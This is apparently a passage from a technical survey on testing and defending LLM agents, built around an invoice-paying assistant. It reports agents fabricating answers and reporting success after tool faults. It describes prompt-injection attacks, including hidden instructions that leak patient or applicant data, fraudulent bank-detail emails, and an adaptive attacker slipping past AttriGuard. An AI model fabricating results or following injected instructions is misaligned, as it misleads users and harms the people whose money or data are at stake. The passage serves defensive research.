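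Feng and colleagues tested agents on 80 tools with 233 arguments, in finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. The agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B. No earlier system did quite the same job, so they wrote a baseline, SelfRef. It rewords a request, analyzes why that didn't confuse the agent and tries again, with the same limit of five runs.

The main measure is the percentage of classes in which at least one run exposed an error:

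| Version | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfRef | 55.6 | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| SelfRef with ranking | 60.8 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| SelfRef with stored strategies | 58.3 | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| TAI3 | 63.5 | 62.4 | 64.3 |

TAI3 beat the baseline by about six to eight points on average, and by 0.7 to 19.5 points across individual domains and models. A simple method that keeps rewording the request could therefore find most of the errors.

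These percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. TAI3 searches for confusing wording, and its instructions require only that a person could work out the meaning "after careful reasoning", so its requests can be harder to understand than the ones people usually give an assistant. A language model also judges whether each new version keeps the original meaning. If it wrongly accepts one that doesn't, TAI3 may count it as an error when the agent correctly follows the new request. TAI3 also found errors in agents running stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but all of the tested models are now old.

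TAI3 checks whether the agent did what the user meant, so it doesn't cover other kinds of harm. Singapore's AI safety institute and its Korean counterpart tested three agents in scenarios modelled on real deployments (Singapore AISI, 2026). The agents often completed the task but also opened information they didn't need or disclosed it to the wrong people.

### Injecting faults into tool results

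TAI3 varies the request. Fault injection keeps the request fixed and makes a tool misbehave. The tester puts a small piece of code between the tool and the model, which intercepts a chosen result and replaces it. Unlike the hostile tool results used to test for prompt injection, the replacement contains no instructions. For `get_supplier`, it could take any of these forms:

| Fault | What the model receives | Sign of trouble |
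|---|---|---|
| Error | "Request timed out" | Explicit |
| Empty result | A success code and no record | The record is missing |
| Wrong type | A list where the account number should be | The format is wrong |
| Stale value | The account that the supplier used last year | None in the result |
| Plausible false value | Another supplier's account number | None in the result |

Engineers have long tested conventional software this way. If `get_supplier` times out, an ordinary payment script either crashes or runs the error-handling code its developer wrote, and both are easy to see. If it returns a stale account number, the failure is harder to notice, because the script would pay that account and log a success.

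An agent could do better than the script, since it might realise that the number conflicts with something it read earlier. But it could also do worse, because even after an explicit error it may make up a value, carry on and tell the user that everything worked. A tester therefore has to check whether the agent recognised the problem as well as whether it completed the task.

### Errors and plausible values

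Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks in 1,920 trials, each with one injected fault or none. Three of the four fault types returned an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument. The fourth changed the content of a result but kept its format, for example by moving a number by 20% to 60%. A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

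Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of trials where the tool call returned an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials where it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

The wrong values had little effect on the final state of the environment. Runs with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for pairs of fault-free runs. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent only reads will change its report but not the environment. The invoice assistant is more exposed because it copies the account number straight into a payment.

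Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied the final answers agents gave the user. They ran four models on 30 tasks with real files and databases, and injected nine types of fault in 2,100 runs. They sorted the answers into correct ones, honest failures (the agent reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result) and fabrications (wrong or unsupported answers stated as fact).

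| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data returned as a success | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine types | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for this case, because the agent correctly added up the rows it received but wrongly assumed they were complete. The 38.3% may also understate the danger, since in more than a quarter of the runs where this fault occurred, it did not change the result.

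Kaynar and colleagues isolated the effect of a result's content by varying only what the tool returned at the same point in the same tasks. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a refusal. Telling the agents never to make up values lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but it didn't help with partial data, presumably because the agents didn't know anything was missing.

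The two studies' findings on reasoning seem to conflict. When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' reasoning step before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Kraishan found that reasoning models detected faults at a rate 9.3 points lower than their non-reasoning counterparts. But Kraishan compared different models and judged them by what they wrote after the fault, so a model that detected the fault but didn't mention it would count as having missed it.

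Retrying a call also works for some faults and not others. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder, 2026) tested a retry rule on the weakest of five agents. On timeout faults, the agent's success rate rose from as low as 30% to 100%. On stale data, it stayed at 30% or 40%, whichever remedy Mazumder tried.

### Silent failures in public APIs

An API is the interface through which one program requests data from another, and many tools do little more than call an API. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, define a silent failure as a response that carries a success code but doesn't answer the request. They sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name, to 15 public research APIs, and 11 failed silently at least once. The chemistry database ChEMBL ignored a misnamed filter and returned a count of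 2,921,148 when the correct count was 4,225.

The researchers then built a catalogue of 400 records whose API could fail in six such ways, and asked agents how many records met certain conditions. Seven open models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of faulty runs on average. Among newer models, the three versions of GPT-5.6 had rates of 89.4% (Sol), 62.3% (Terra) and 59.0% (Luna).

A simple rule can expose many of these faults. The number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't must equal the total. If the API ignores the filter, both queries return 400, and 800 is not 400. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Dip and colleagues had the harness run the extra queries and compared three ways of using the outcome:

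| What the harness does after a failed check | Wrong answers, seven open models |
|---|---|
| Warns the agent | 70.1% |
| Warns the agent, which may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withholds the number | 1.7% |

Most of the open models used the number despite the warning. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, with 11.3% wrong answers after a warning alone, but Luna did slightly worse with the warning than without it. Withholding the number was the only method that worked for every model.

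However, it mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer, and the share of correct answers under faults also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. Dip and colleagues also tested six new types of fault without a model. In those tests, withholding cut wrong results only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because some faults never broke the rule.

The rule also can't be used to check `get_supplier`, which fetches one record and doesn't count anything. Dip and colleagues found that at least one exact check was possible for all 43 search and list operations they examined, but for only five of the 16 operations that look up a record by its identifier.

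### An old account number with a success code

Suppose the printing firm changed banks in the spring and the company updated its register. The clerk asks the assistant to pay this morning's invoice. The tester makes `get_supplier` return last year's record with a success code, then runs one version of the test in which the invoice gives no account number and another in which it gives the current one.

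| What the assistant does | Invoice gives no account number | Invoice gives the current account |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the clerk to confirm the account before paying | Acceptable | Acceptable if it points out that the numbers differ |
| Makes no payment and explains why | Acceptable but overcautious | Acceptable |
| Pays the old account and reports success | Harmful, but the assistant had no evidence of a problem | Failure |
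| Pays the account on the invoice | Not possible | Failure, even though the firm gets its money |
| Makes no payment but reports success | Failure | Failure |

Paying the account on the invoice is a failure because a fraudster's email could redirect a payment in exactly the same way.

When the invoice gives no account number, preventing a payment to the old account requires changes outside the model. The register could show when someone last changed the record, or the bank could check the account against the firm's name. A rule that `pay_invoice` accepts only accounts from the register would have to read the current record. If it used the same stale copy as `get_supplier`, it would approve the old account.

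The two versions differ only in what the assistant could have known. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that in fault injection generally, two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though a later tool call revealed the truth in only one of them. The tester should therefore record whether the correct account number appeared in the trace before the payment.

The tester also needs runs without a fault, to catch an assistant that questions every payment. Finally, the tester has to decide whether a second lookup returns the same outdated record. If it does, two matching results don't show that the record is current. In the experiments by Dip and colleagues, sending every call twice left 74.4% of answers wrong when the fault persisted. It also repeated bookings, payments or messages an average of 2.36 times per run, so any retry rule for the invoice assistant should cover `get_supplier` and leave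 out `pay_invoice`.

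## Tracing untrusted content through a recorded run

When the invoice assistant pays the wrong account, the trace records every email it read and every call it made, but not why the model chose that account number. The number could have come from an email or the register, or the model could have made it up, and the tester has to work out which. In conventional programs, dynamic taint analysis identifies the sources that contributed to a result by labelling values as they move, and several groups have tried to adapt it to agents.

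### Too few labels or too many

Neither of the simple rules for tracking taint works well inside a language model. Exact matching misses reworded text, such as an amount that an email spells out in words and the model enters as a number. The conservative rule gives the model's output the labels of everything it has read, so even a legitimate payment carries the label of every email in the prompt.

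Under the cautious rule, every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured it in simulated systems of different sizes and layouts. The layout strongly affected how far labels spread, but better design could not fully prevent the loss of usefulness.

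One way to reduce the labels on an answer is to find the few messages that influenced it and regenerate it from those messages alone. The new answer needs only the labels of those messages. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* as a possible addition to their system, which uses the cautious rule.

### Content flow, control influence and memory

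NeuroTaint, presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), looks for more specific evidence. After the run, it examines the trace and tries to connect each sink call to the sources that affected it. A source can affect a sink in two ways.

In a content flow, material from the source appears in the sink's arguments, copied or reworded. In one of the paper's examples, a web page contains a confidential patient note and a hidden request for a research agent to paraphrase the note in its report. The report gives the patient's diagnosis and treatment without copying a sentence from the page.

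In control influence, the source changes whether or how the agent calls the sink, but none of the source's content appears in the call. Suppose an email to the invoice assistant says that all overdue invoices must be paid today. The assistant then pays a second supplier, taking the amount from that supplier's invoice and the account from the register. The email caused this payment, but searching the payment's arguments would not reveal that.

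Either effect can pass through memory from one session to another. In another example from the paper, an agent saves a financial forecast from a document in its long-term memory. Three days later, a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and includes it. The second session's trace shows the retrieval but not the original document, so a tracker that starts over with each session cannot connect the forecast to the document.

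### NeuroTaint's provenance graph

NeuroTaint connects sessions with a provenance graph, a record of where data came from and where it went. The operator lists which tools are sources and which are sinks. For each tool call, NeuroTaint adds a node containing the tool's name, its arguments, the session and any taint labels. Each label records the source call, its time and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

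When the agent writes labelled content to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels with it as metadata. It also saves the whole graph at the end of the session. If the agent retrieves the content later, NeuroTaint restores the labels and the link to the original source. This only works if the memory store keeps the metadata.

An agent may read a stored note and make no use of it, so NeuroTaint does not count a retrieval alone as a finding. At the next sink call, it tests each source whose labels lead to that call.

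### Four checks for content flow

NeuroTaint first tests for content flow. It runs four checks, from the most exact to the most general, and stops at the first match. In the formulas below, *s* is the source's text and *a* is an argument of the sink.

1. Planted token. NeuroTaint adds a unique random string to whatever the source tool returns. The score is 1 if the string appears in *a* and 0 if it doesn't. A match is nearly conclusive, but the model may drop the token when it rewrites the text, and it has no reason to copy one into an account number. The token also has to be in place before the run, so this check can't be applied to an old trace.

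2. Longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is |LCS(*s*, *a*)| / min(|*s*|, |*a*|), and 0.15 is enough for a match. The check finds partial copies, such as a quoted address, but misses a complete rewording.

3. Embedding similarity. An embedding model turns each text into a vector **e**, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, **e**(*s*)·**e**(*a*) / (‖**e**(*s*)‖ ‖**e**(*a*)‖). The threshold is 0.60, or 0.85 for content retrieved from memory. This check can find a paraphrase, but one hostile sentence in a long page barely changes the page's vector.

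4. Comparison by fragment. NeuroTaint splits the source into chunks of a few sentences and compares each chunk with *a* by embedding. This can find a hostile paragraph in a long page. However, it can miss a message spread thinly over many chunks, and it can match a chunk that merely concerns the same topic.

The second check is prone to accidental matches when arguments are short. For example, if a payment is 240 and an email mentions "invoice 2 of 14, due 30 June", the digits 2, 4 and 0 appear in the email in that order, so a character-by-character comparison gives the maximum score of 1. Even if the comparison counted only unbroken runs, one shared digit would give 0.33, more than twice the threshold.

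Payments are difficult for the embedding checks too, because an account number has almost no meaning to compare. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) warns that embedding similarity fails on short or restructured outputs. Text matching also can't distinguish between two sources that contain the same value. If a genuine invoice gives the same account number as the register, the payment matches both, whichever one the model used.

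### Would the action have happened anyway?

If all four checks fail but a labelled source still leads to the sink, NeuroTaint tests for control influence. It replaces the source's result in the run's history with a neutral placeholder, such as a message that a search found nothing. It then tries to establish whether the agent would still have made the same call.

The paper's wording suggests two ways of doing this. Its definition of control influence refers to a second execution without the source's content, and one example describes NeuroTaint as querying the agent again. But the method it describes in detail uses a judge model to predict what the agent would do, without re-running it. The printed prompt gives the judge the original and altered histories, and the judge returns a yes or no on whether the agent would still make the call in the altered one, along with a confidence score and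 a reason.

A prediction uses only 457 tokens per query on average and doesn't require a working copy of the agent's tools. But the judge can be wrong about what the agent would do, especially if the two use different models. A single yes or no also hides cases where the agent would make the call in some runs but not others. The confidence score doesn't solve this, because it is the judge's own estimate and, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, not a calibrated probability. Re-running the agent would provide more direct evidence.

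The order of the checks creates another gap. Suppose an email supplies the amount for a payment and also leads the assistant to skip its usual confirmation. NeuroTaint would detect the copied amount and stop, so it would never test whether the email had caused the skipped confirmation.

### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark with labels for flows between sources and sinks, so they built TaintBench, which has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 open-source agent frameworks. Half are designed to contain a flow, and the rest are not, although a source and a sink may both appear in the run. The researchers ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and counted a detection if NeuroTaint flagged at least three runs.

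NeuroTaint flagged 187 of the 200 scenarios with a flow and 16 of the 200 without one. Its precision was therefore 92.1% and its recall 93.5%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.928.

| Evidence the scenario was designed to require | Scenarios | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Planted token | 15 | 15 |
| Copied text | 45 | 45 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| Matching fragment | 15 | 15 |
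| Control influence | 40 | 37 |

The paper presents these figures as evidence that each check is needed and calls them ablation results. An ablation would turn off one check at a time and measure the loss, but the paper reports no such runs. The table groups scenarios by their design, so it doesn't show which check made each detection.

The paper's examples suggest that this matters. Its main example of control influence is a search result containing an instruction for the agent to upload its findings to a certain web address. The agent's call contains that address, so the string check could have found the flow. In an example meant to show the need for embeddings, the source and the argument share an email address that makes up about a third of the shorter text, well above the string check's threshold of 0.15.

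Of the 13 flows that NeuroTaint missed, ten depended on similar meaning, often after several rounds of rewording, and three were cases of control influence. NeuroTaint also wrongly flagged all 14 TaintBench scenarios in which the sink's text is on the same topic as the source but doesn't come from it. These false alarms are more worrying than the misses, because real agents usually act on the topic they have just been reading about. If all 200 scenarios without a flow had been like these 14, and NeuroTaint had flagged them all, its precision would have been about 48%.

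One of the settings may also help explain the low number of false alarms elsewhere. Cai and colleagues used a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for what they call "safe-control policies". If these policies apply to the harmless scenarios, NeuroTaint was less sensitive in the cases where a match would have been a false alarm. A tester with a new trace wouldn't know in advance whether it was harmless, and so whether to use the stricter threshold.

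The labels follow the design of each scenario, so a scenario keeps its positive label even if the model ignores the hostile text. Two of the paper's authors reviewed every scenario template and a selection of traces, and finalized the labels before comparing detectors. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agents, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%. Cai and colleagues suggest that stronger models stopped some attacks before they reached a sink, which would leave no flow to detect. The recall figure doesn't separate those runs from real misses.

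### Rules enforced during the run

NeuroTaint reports flows after the run, when the agent may already have transferred money. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, checks each tool call before the harness executes it. It labels every piece of data with its integrity (trusted or untrusted) and its confidentiality (who may read it). Combined data is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result.

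The basic rule is that a consequential call must be trusted. Because the model's output inherits the labels of the whole conversation, this rule would stop the invoice assistant from paying anyone once it had read an email. Another rule lets the agent send information only to people who are allowed to read it.

FIDES reduces this over-tainting by hiding untrusted text from the main model. It stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The main model can pass the variable to a tool, or to a second model that has no tools and can summarise the text or extract a detail from it. The conversation stays trusted unless the main model reads the variable's contents.

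Costa and colleagues measured the cost of the rules on AgentDojo's harmless tasks, using GPT-4o:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the lost tasks in three environments. In Travel, where the rules already allowed most of the necessary calls, the variables only made the work harder for the model. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used them better and completed 68% of the Travel tasks.

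The researchers themselves counted no successful attacks with the rules on. However, they had marked as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack uses. An operator has no list of the fields that attacks will use, and an attack through a field wrongly marked as trusted would pass the check.

CaMeL separates planning from reading more strictly. Its main model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a program that specifies the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, processes the untrusted data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL records the sources and permitted readers of each value, and a policy uses these records to allow or deny each call. Untrusted data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can't add a new path.

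These protections don't depend on the model recognising an attack, so they can work against attacks nobody has tested. But they hold only where the tracking is complete. FIDES guarantees that secret data won't flow directly into places an outsider can see, but the outsider might still infer something from which tools the agent calls. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a similar gap in CaMeL. If a program skips an assignment because of a secret value, the variable keeps its public label even though it now reveals something about the secret. The paper also reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the system's success on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

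Labels can also disappear when one agent calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database. The coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed job applicants' data to an outsider. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. None succeeded when the agents passed instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

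### Comparing FIDES with NeuroTaint

Cai and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.522 for FIDES on TaintBench, far below NeuroTaint's 0.928. But FIDES is a guard that has to decide before each call runs, so it may reasonably block a call that could be unsafe. TaintBench counts such blocks as false alarms, and FIDES raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint analyzes the completed trace without that time pressure, and it can restore labels from earlier sessions and consult a judge model. The benchmark's positive scenarios also cover exactly the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was designed to find.

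Even so, the FIDES results are surprisingly poor. A detector that flagged all 400 scenarios would have a higher F1 score (0.667) than FIDES. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, and those four account for 40 of its 92 misses.

The original design should behave differently. Under Costa and colleagues' basic rule, once the main model has read untrusted text, every later consequential call in that conversation fails the check. The rule should therefore catch control influence within a session as well as content flow, but it would also raise many false alarms. The version tested on TaintBench instead looked for known paths between source and sink tools, so its score is weak evidence of how well FIDES works as a guard.

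Cai and colleagues also found that the systems had almost identical F1 scores on InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that label unsafe actions instead of flows.

### When a flow is a fault

Suppose a tester uses NeuroTaint to check a legitimate payment to the printing firm. The amount due appears only in the firm's email, which is untrusted because anyone can write to the inbox. The assistant therefore has to pass untrusted content into `pay_invoice` to do what the clerk asked. NeuroTaint would correctly report a flow even though nothing has gone wrong.

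Testing whether the email caused the payment doesn't help either. Without the email there would be no invoice to pay, so a legitimate payment depends on the email as much as a fraudulent one does. A rule that blocks every payment influenced by untrusted text would stop both. Costa and colleagues saw this in AgentDojo's banking environment, where many tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked most of the resulting actions, as it was designed to.

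Cai and colleagues gave the flows NeuroTaint flagged to a second model, which judged whether each action was unsafe. Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed all 16 false alarms and marked 179 of the 187 real flows as unsafe. But the researchers counted every real flow as unsafe when scoring, and they instructed the model to treat harmless test markers as sensitive content. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the model could recognise a legitimate flow, such as one carrying the amount from a genuine invoice.

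A more useful rule for the invoice assistant would treat each argument separately. The amount may come from the email, but the account must come from the register. FIDES can express such rules, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in its body. For recorded runs, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a provenance graph that stores the sources of each argument. In this graph, a legitimate payment would link `read_email` to the amount and `get_supplier` to the account. If the assistant acted on a fraudulent email about a change of bank, the link to the account would come from `read_email` instead, and the tester could report a fault.

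The rule would still allow some fraud. If an email asks for £2,400 when the firm is owed £240, the inflated amount takes the same route as a correct one. To catch it, the tester needs to know what the company ordered.

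## Re-running a recorded run to find what caused an action

NeuroTaint's test for control influence uses a judge model to predict what an agent would have done without a certain email. A tester who has a working copy of the agent can instead run it without the email. In this method, called counterfactual replay, the tester restores a recorded run to the point just before a step, changes or removes one input, and lets the agent continue from that point several times. The tester then compares how often the action occurs with and without the change.

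Suppose the invoice assistant has paid an account named in a fraudulent email about a change of bank. The tester makes 40 copies of the run from just before the model chose the account. The tester leaves the email unchanged in 20 copies and replaces the sentence about the bank with a harmless one in the other 20. If the assistant pays the fraudster in 16 of the unchanged copies and in none of the others, the sentence about the bank caused the payments. If it pays the fraudster in only two of the unchanged copies, the recorded payment was a rare event, and 20 runs of each kind are too few to show whether the sentence mattered.

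The unchanged copies are needed because agents often act differently on a second run even when the tester changes nothing. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restarted failed runs at a random step and had the agent repeat its original action there, and the agent then completed the task 27.7% of the time. A tester who made a change, re-ran the agent once and saw it succeed could credit the change with a recovery that would have happened without it. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) makes the same objection to restarting the whole task, since one success doesn't show that anyone corrected the original fault.

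### What the tester has to restore

To learn which call the model would make next, the tester needs only the prompt and the same model with the same settings. No tool has to run. To learn whether the run would still end in a wrong payment, the tester also has to restore everything the tools depend on:

| Part of the state | What can go wrong if the tester doesn't restore it |
|---|---|
| Files and databases | `pay_invoice` refuses because the invoice is already marked as paid |
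| Inbox | The assistant finds emails that arrived after the original run |
| Clock | An invoice that was due today is now overdue |
| Results from outside services | A supplier's website shows different prices |
| Random-number sequences | Simulated tool failures affect different calls |

The tester can load a saved snapshot of this state or rebuild it by re-running the recorded actions from the start. Canale and Soulis rebuild it, in a simulated back office where the same call in the same state always gives the same result. Before changing anything, their program checks that every tool result matches the recording byte for byte.

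Snapshots can be incomplete in ways that are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random. The restored data was identical to the original, but the snapshots left out the position in the random-number sequence that decides which calls fail. The restored runs therefore differed from the original in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Five restored copies of each state matched one another, so comparing the copies would not have exposed the fault. Saving and restoring the position in the random-number sequence removed every difference.

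A fixed script made the tool calls in this experiment, and the differences never changed the final result of a task. The experiment doesn't show how much such differences would distort conclusions about a real agent.

Even a perfect snapshot doesn't guarantee that the model will give the same reply. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, and the replies didn't match in any of four comparisons. A model that they served themselves reproduced all 34 calls. With hosted models, the tester usually has to compare how often an action occurs over repeated runs.

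### AttriGuard's test for each tool call

Removing a whole email can stop a legitimate payment as well as a fraudulent one. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by weakening the commands in a tool's results but keeping the facts.

The guard AttriGuard sorts tool calls into two categories while the agent runs. A call is intent-supported if the user's request, given what has happened so far, justifies it. Paying the printing firm falls in this category, even though the amount comes from an email. A call is observation-driven if the model makes it only because untrusted content had more influence than the request warrants, such as forwarding a salary letter because of an instruction in an email.

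In principle, one could measure the influence of tool results on a call *c* as

log *p*(*c*) − log *p*₀(*c*)

where *p* is the probability of the call given the original results and *p*₀ is its probability when the results supply facts but no steering. If the assistant would forward the letter with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, the score is about 2.08. For a legitimate payment with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, it is about 0.06. Commercial models generally don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses a yes-or-no test:

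1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it.
2. A second model rewrites the tool results. It turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports, so "Pay this today" might become "The text says that payment should happen today." A stricter setting also weakens claims that one action requires another.
3. The agent's model receives its original past actions with the rewritten results and proposes its next calls again. Keeping the past actions fixed stops the two runs from drifting apart for unrelated reasons.
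4. If the replay contains the same call with the same arguments, the original call goes ahead. If only the arguments differ, a judge model decides whether the call still fits the user's request. If the tool is missing from the replay, AttriGuard blocks the call.

The replayed calls never run, so AttriGuard doesn't need a copy of the bank or the inbox. The agent keeps working from the original results, which preserves details such as amounts. In a test where the agent acted on the rewritten results instead, it completed 61.76% of harmless tasks, compared with 70.59% under the normal design.

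They tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four standard attack templates. Here are the results for two models, with CaMeL, the system that plans before reading untrusted data, for comparison:

| Model and defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Seconds per task under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, none | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 32.4 |
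| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | 165.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, none | 59.8% | 15.5% | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AttriGuard | 54.4% | 0% | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL | 37.0% | 0% | 105.4 |

AttriGuard roughly tripled the running time. It also doubled the Llama agent's token use, not counting tokens used by the model that rewrites the results. The Gemini agent used hardly any more tokens with AttriGuard, because without a defence it had spent many tokens carrying out the attackers' tasks.

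Fixed templates are a weak test, so the researchers also gave an automated attacker a description of AttriGuard and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attacker beat AttriGuard in four cases with Gemini and six with Llama. Other defences that had stopped nearly all the fixed-template attacks failed in 25% to 82% of cases. AttriGuard ran at a stricter setting in this test than it did for the task completion rates in the table, so its low failure rate shouldn't be read alongside them.

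All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. An agent might reasonably do that while researching a task, so a hint that the site had more information was enough, and the rewriting had no command to weaken. A fraudulent change of bank details could get through in the same way. If an email states the new account number as a fact, the rewritten version still contains it. The replay may then copy the same number, and AttriGuard would allow the payment. The company would still need the rule that the account must come from the register.

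AttriGuard runs only one replay per step, so ordinary variation in the model's output can look like an attack. These errors add up in long tasks. If each legitimate call had a 99% chance of passing, a task with 18 calls would finish without a false alarm only about 83% of the time. He, Zhu and colleagues suggest that this kind of instability is why Llama's completion rate on AgentDojo's travel tasks was about 20 percentage points lower with the guard on.

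### Finding the step that decided the outcome

A developer who knows that the assistant paid the wrong account needs to know which of its decisions to correct. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a program that tests each step in turn. The program keeps the recorded actions before the step, has the model decide that step again, and lets the run continue to the end. Repeating this many times estimates the probability of a bad outcome, with a confidence interval. The program can also force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model.

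Restarting a run from one step makes it hard to isolate that step's effect, because the model also decides again at every later step. Suppose the assistant chooses the account at the third of five steps and gets it wrong 30% of the time. Restarting from step 3 lowers the probability of a wrong payment from 1, its value in the recorded run, to 0.3. Restarting from step 1 or 2 has the same effect, because the model still chooses the account again at step 3. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a restart still clearly changes the outcome, and calls it the point of commitment. Here it is step 3, because a restart from step 4 keeps the wrong account.

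### When two steps must both fail

Some harm needs more than one mistake. Suppose a wrong payment happens only if the model takes the account from the email and then skips the clerk's confirmation. In the recorded run it did both. If the model decides again, each step fails with probability 0.3, whatever happens at the other. The tester can redraw either step (have the model decide it again) while keeping the other as recorded, or redraw both:

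| Steps redrawn | Probability of a wrong payment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 |
| Account only | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Confirmation only | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.91 |

Adding the two single effects gives 1.40, but a probability can't fall by more than 1, and redrawing both steps lowers the probability of the payment by only 0.91. The payment happens only if both mistakes do, so avoiding either one prevents it, and the sum counts much of the same reduction twice.

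The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids the double counting. It averages each step's contribution over every order in which the tester could redraw the steps. If the account comes first, redrawing it lowers the probability by 0.70, from 1 to 0.3. Redrawing the confirmation then lowers it by another 0.21, from 0.3 to 0.09. In the opposite order, the contributions swap. Each step's share is therefore

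(0.70 + 0.21) / 2 = 0.455

and the two shares add up to 0.91.

These shares show how responsibility is divided, but not how many errors a repair would prevent. A developer who made the confirmation reliable would prevent every wrong payment of this kind, even though the confirmation's share is only 45.5%.

Shah ran the program on a synthetic model with this structure and a third, irrelevant step. The program estimated shares of 0.44, 0.45 and about zero, which add up to 0.909 before rounding. This is a good check of the calculation because the true structure was known, but it doesn't show that the program finds the right causes in real agents, whose steps may be far less independent. The demonstrations with agents also use mock tools.

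### Testing a diagnosis by applying it

ReplayRCA is a benchmark for models that diagnose failed runs. The diagnosing model receives the complete trace and outputs one step and one replacement action. Five times, the program restores the state before that step, executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue alone. It then does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

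In one failure, an agent had refunded a customer for late deliveries, but its email was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 diagnosing models replaced the email at step 43. With each replacement, the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model changed a refund at step 42, which lowered the agent's success from three of five attempts to none, a score of −60 points.

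Across 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. The lowest score was 32.3. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. There were five failures that no model repaired.

The benchmark covers only failures that recur. Of 124 clean failures by small models, 62 passed the consistency tests, and the rest were too likely to succeed when re-run. Results for recurring failures may not apply to occasional ones, which are common in agents and harder to investigate by replay.

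Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise the agents live, with one chance to replace an action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed the finished failures but 30.6 when it supervised the same runs. The other three models that did both showed no clear difference. A model's good explanation of a failure is therefore weak evidence that the model would have prevented it.

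### Explanations from logs compared with replays

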